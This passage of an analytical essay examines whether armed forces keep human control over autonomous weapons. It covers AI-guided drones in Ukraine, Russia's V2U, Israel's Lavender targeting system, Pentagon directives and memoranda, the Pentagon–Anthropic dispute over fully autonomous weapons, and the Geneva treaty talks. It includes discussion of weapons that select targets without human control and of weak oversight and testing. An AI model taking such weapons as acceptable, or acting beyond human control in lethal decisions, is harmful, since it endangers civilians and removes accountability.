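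Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, estimated in 2025 that guidance of this kind raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Companies that sell the equipment make similar claims. An improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain because nobody appears to have published a controlled trial.

The software company Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth nearly $50 million, or about $1,500 per kit. Ukrainian firms sell simpler modules for much less. According to Bondar, Ukraine's government ordered only about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024.

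Some operations have combined remote control with guidance that works when the link to the operator fails. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at Russian airfields with drones hidden in lorries. The SBU said that operators flew the drones remotely and that some drones, after losing their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI. This resembles the combined weapon in the earlier example, which is under its operator's control until the link fails and then attacks on its own. The bombers were parked, and Ukrainian planners had chosen them in advance.

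| | Radio link | Fibre-optic cable | On-board guidance for the last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Control in the final seconds | Until jamming cuts the link | Until impact, unless the fibre breaks | None if jamming has cut the link |
| Reported success | 20–40% reach the target | Up to about 80%, poorly sourced | 70–80%, without a published trial |
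| Documented numbers in Ukraine | Millions a year | 374,000 delivered in 2025 | Tens of thousands ordered |
| Main weakness | Jamming | Weight, snagging, price of fibre | Losing or confusing targets |

In the best-documented cases, both armies responded to jamming without letting the drone choose what to attack. This counts against the simplest argument that armed forces will accept weapons they cannot fully control, which is that a force that loses its link will let the weapon choose the target. It is weaker evidence that officers value control for its own sake, because they had practical reasons to keep it. Fibre-optic cable was on sale and worked, while software could not easily tell the two sides apart because both use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

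Fibre-optic cable also fails to address two other reasons for autonomy. It cannot reach targets hundreds of kilometres away, and it does not reduce the number of people an attack requires. According to CSIS, an attack by one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. An army short of soldiers might let drones choose their own targets even if nobody jammed them.

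### Drones that choose their own targets

CSIS considers Russia's V2U the nearest thing to a fully autonomous drone. Ukraine's military intelligence service examined captured V2Us in 2025 and reported that they carried an American Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made board, navigated by comparing camera images of the ground with stored ones, and could search for and select targets. The hardware is good evidence that the drone can analyse images in flight, but it does not show whether a person or the software picked the target in any particular attack. Ukraine also benefits from publicising Russian lawlessness and the American chips that reach Russia despite sanctions.

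Bondar and her co-author Matt Mande write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the drone itself, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Their strict standard may explain part of the contradiction, since it requires a drone to plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find its target and choose how to strike. A drone that falls short could still be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's less demanding definition. Bondar and Mande also want the United States to move faster, and the claim about Russia helps their argument. It is safer to conclude that Russia has probably used drones able to select targets, in unknown numbers and with unknown results.

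CSIS describes automatic target recognition as routine on the Ukrainian side. Such software can mark a vehicle on the screen and let the pilot decide whether to strike. Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* lists greater autonomy to avoid jamming among the reasons for Ukraine's gains in 2026, but autonomy can refer to navigation as well as target selection.

Russia has also added control to a weapon that had none. In October 2025 it launched about 5,300 Shahed-type long-range drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Most of these drones fly to fixed coordinates, much as the V-1 flew a preset course. Ukrainian officials have found cameras and radio modems on some of them, which let an operator steer towards a moving target such as a train. Russia accepted the risk of jamming to gain accuracy, as the US Navy did when it put a data link on the Tomahawk.

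### Israel and China

Israel's best-documented change since 2022 concerns software that recommends targets. Intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that a system called Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had approved its use after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. At that rate, it would have marked about 3,700 people wrongly. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

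People ordered the strikes and could call off some of them, so the dispute is over how much of the target selection they left to the software. If the officers' account is right, it supports the prediction that armed forces loosen their rules when errors harm bystanders but not their own troops.

China has fought no war in this period, so the evidence is mostly displays and official statements. Its military parade in September 2025 included unmanned aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. The parade is evidence that China has built such machines, but it doesn't show how they choose targets. China does own the Harpy, which needs no operator.

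### American programmes and rules

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had a budget of $225 million, replaced it in late 2025. According to CSIS, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group's work in fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the earlier budget.

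On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes congressional support for the command as doubtful.

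This money is evidence that the Pentagon wants large numbers of drones. It is much weaker evidence that the Pentagon wants drones to select targets, because officials also call machines "autonomous" if they only navigate by themselves.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 still appeared to be in force in early December 2026. When it was released, Breaking Defense concluded that it imposed no major new limits. It also does not define "appropriate levels" of human judgement, an omission Human Rights Watch criticised. Its main safeguard is review by senior officials, but there is almost no public record of these reviews. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker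 questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has since said little about which weapons it has reviewed.

A decade without a full review could mean that nobody wanted such a weapon, which would support the case for refusal, or that programme managers kept their weapons just below the threshold for one. Tan notes that some weapons can already act fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how troops use them. Commanders could lift such a restriction in a war much faster than engineers could build a new weapon.

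The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action could mean stopping an attack, or only fixing the software afterwards.

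The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April is more explicit, warning that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also cautions against relying on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, another official said that the directive itself keeps a human in the loop for such decisions. That is incorrect, because the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review.

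Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurried rewrite mainly because of the danger to American troops. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that enemies might trigger accidents so that host countries would close their bases to US forces. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first.

Evidence from inside the Pentagon gives Horowitz only limited support. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, as careful teams should. But four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone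 would monitor the systems after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey does not show how common these problems are.

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its independent testing office by two-thirds. Those who predict that armed forces will accept weapons they cannot fully control expect rules to loosen and testing to shorten when a rival seems to be ahead. The proposed cut and the rushed rewrite fit that prediction, even though nobody is jamming American drones on the scale seen in Ukraine.

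Congress is moving partly in the opposite direction. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, approved a bill requiring autonomous weapons to allow supervision by operators and include "methods for intervention or termination". That would require some control after launch, which the current directive does not. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It urges the Pentagon, however, to use autonomous weapons as much as possible. Its supporters want both more of these weapons and more control over them, which neither theoretical case rules out. The House version leaves far more to the Pentagon.

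### The dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already supplied the Pentagon's classified networks. It refused contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance within the United States.

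Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them and could not be counted on to exercise the judgement that trained troops do. He said the company had offered to help improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. For now, he wanted a human to make the final decision to use force.

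The Pentagon said it did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. In its view, a supplier's restriction could endanger troops by making a tool unavailable during an operation. An official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. Commanders, unlike a company's executives, answer to elected leaders and Congress.

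When negotiations failed, the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Liang calls the government's actions unprecedented and coercive. Anthropic sued in March.

The June memorandum does not name Anthropic, but it makes the Pentagon's view general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) interprets the memorandum as ending contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is somewhat narrower, since it applies to companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy and allows waivers of up to a year.

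General Power opposed a destruct command for much the same reason, fearing that somebody else might use it to disable his missiles. The Pentagon's position in 2026 is likewise compatible with a strong wish for control, as long as the Pentagon holds it. Amodei was concerned with predictability, and a government can own a system outright, with no supplier able to interfere, and still be unable to predict its behaviour.

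The dispute does not clearly show what the Pentagon intends to field, because the Pentagon fought hard for permission to do something it said it did not want to do. Officials may have only refused to set a precedent, since a company that restricts one use could later restrict another. But they approved the doctrine foreseeing "completely autonomous systems" within weeks of the dispute, so they probably also wanted to keep the option of fielding them.

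Anthropic's restrictions allowed heavy use of its models in choosing targets. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers were working at once, so each may have had much longer than that to decide. Early in the war the United States hit a girls' school, killing an estimated 120 children, reportedly because out-of-date data listed it as a military site. These reports do not establish that AI selected the school, and a person using wrong data can approve the same kind of strike without AI.

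### The treaty talks in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it would be binding. A group of government experts is to recommend its legal form in 2028, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet.

NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. Campaign groups wanted a treaty protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that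 target people, and for restrictions on the rest.

The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations rejected even the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block what all the others want.

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. At the previous review conference, in 2021, American diplomats said a non-binding text would do much to clarify what that law requires. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, published that year, attributed Russia's resistance to its traditional reluctance to commit itself in advance, and both the American and Russian positions to the importance of the two countries' arms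 industries.

Opposing a treaty is only weak evidence that a state plans to field weapons it cannot control. The United States might fear that broad wording would ban the Phalanx gun or the Patriot's automatic mode, or that Russia would sign and cheat, since an inspector cannot easily tell from a drone's hardware whether its software selects targets. But a government certain it would never want such weapons would have less to lose from a ban. American and Russian resistance suggests that both want to keep the option of fielding them, and Russia's use of the V2U is further evidence that Russia does.

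Support for a treaty can be just as hard to interpret. A state gives up little by supporting one if it has no such weapons and no enemy likely to use them. China has said it favours a ban, but in a 2022 paper it described unacceptable weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn to exceed people's expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, adding a working off switch would make it legal. Hardly any general would want a weapon with all five, so the ban would restrict China very little.

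America's allies are divided over "meaningful human control." The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for it in a joint statement in September 2025 and that Australia did not join them. A state that signs can still change course later, as five countries did when they left the ban on anti-personnel mines.
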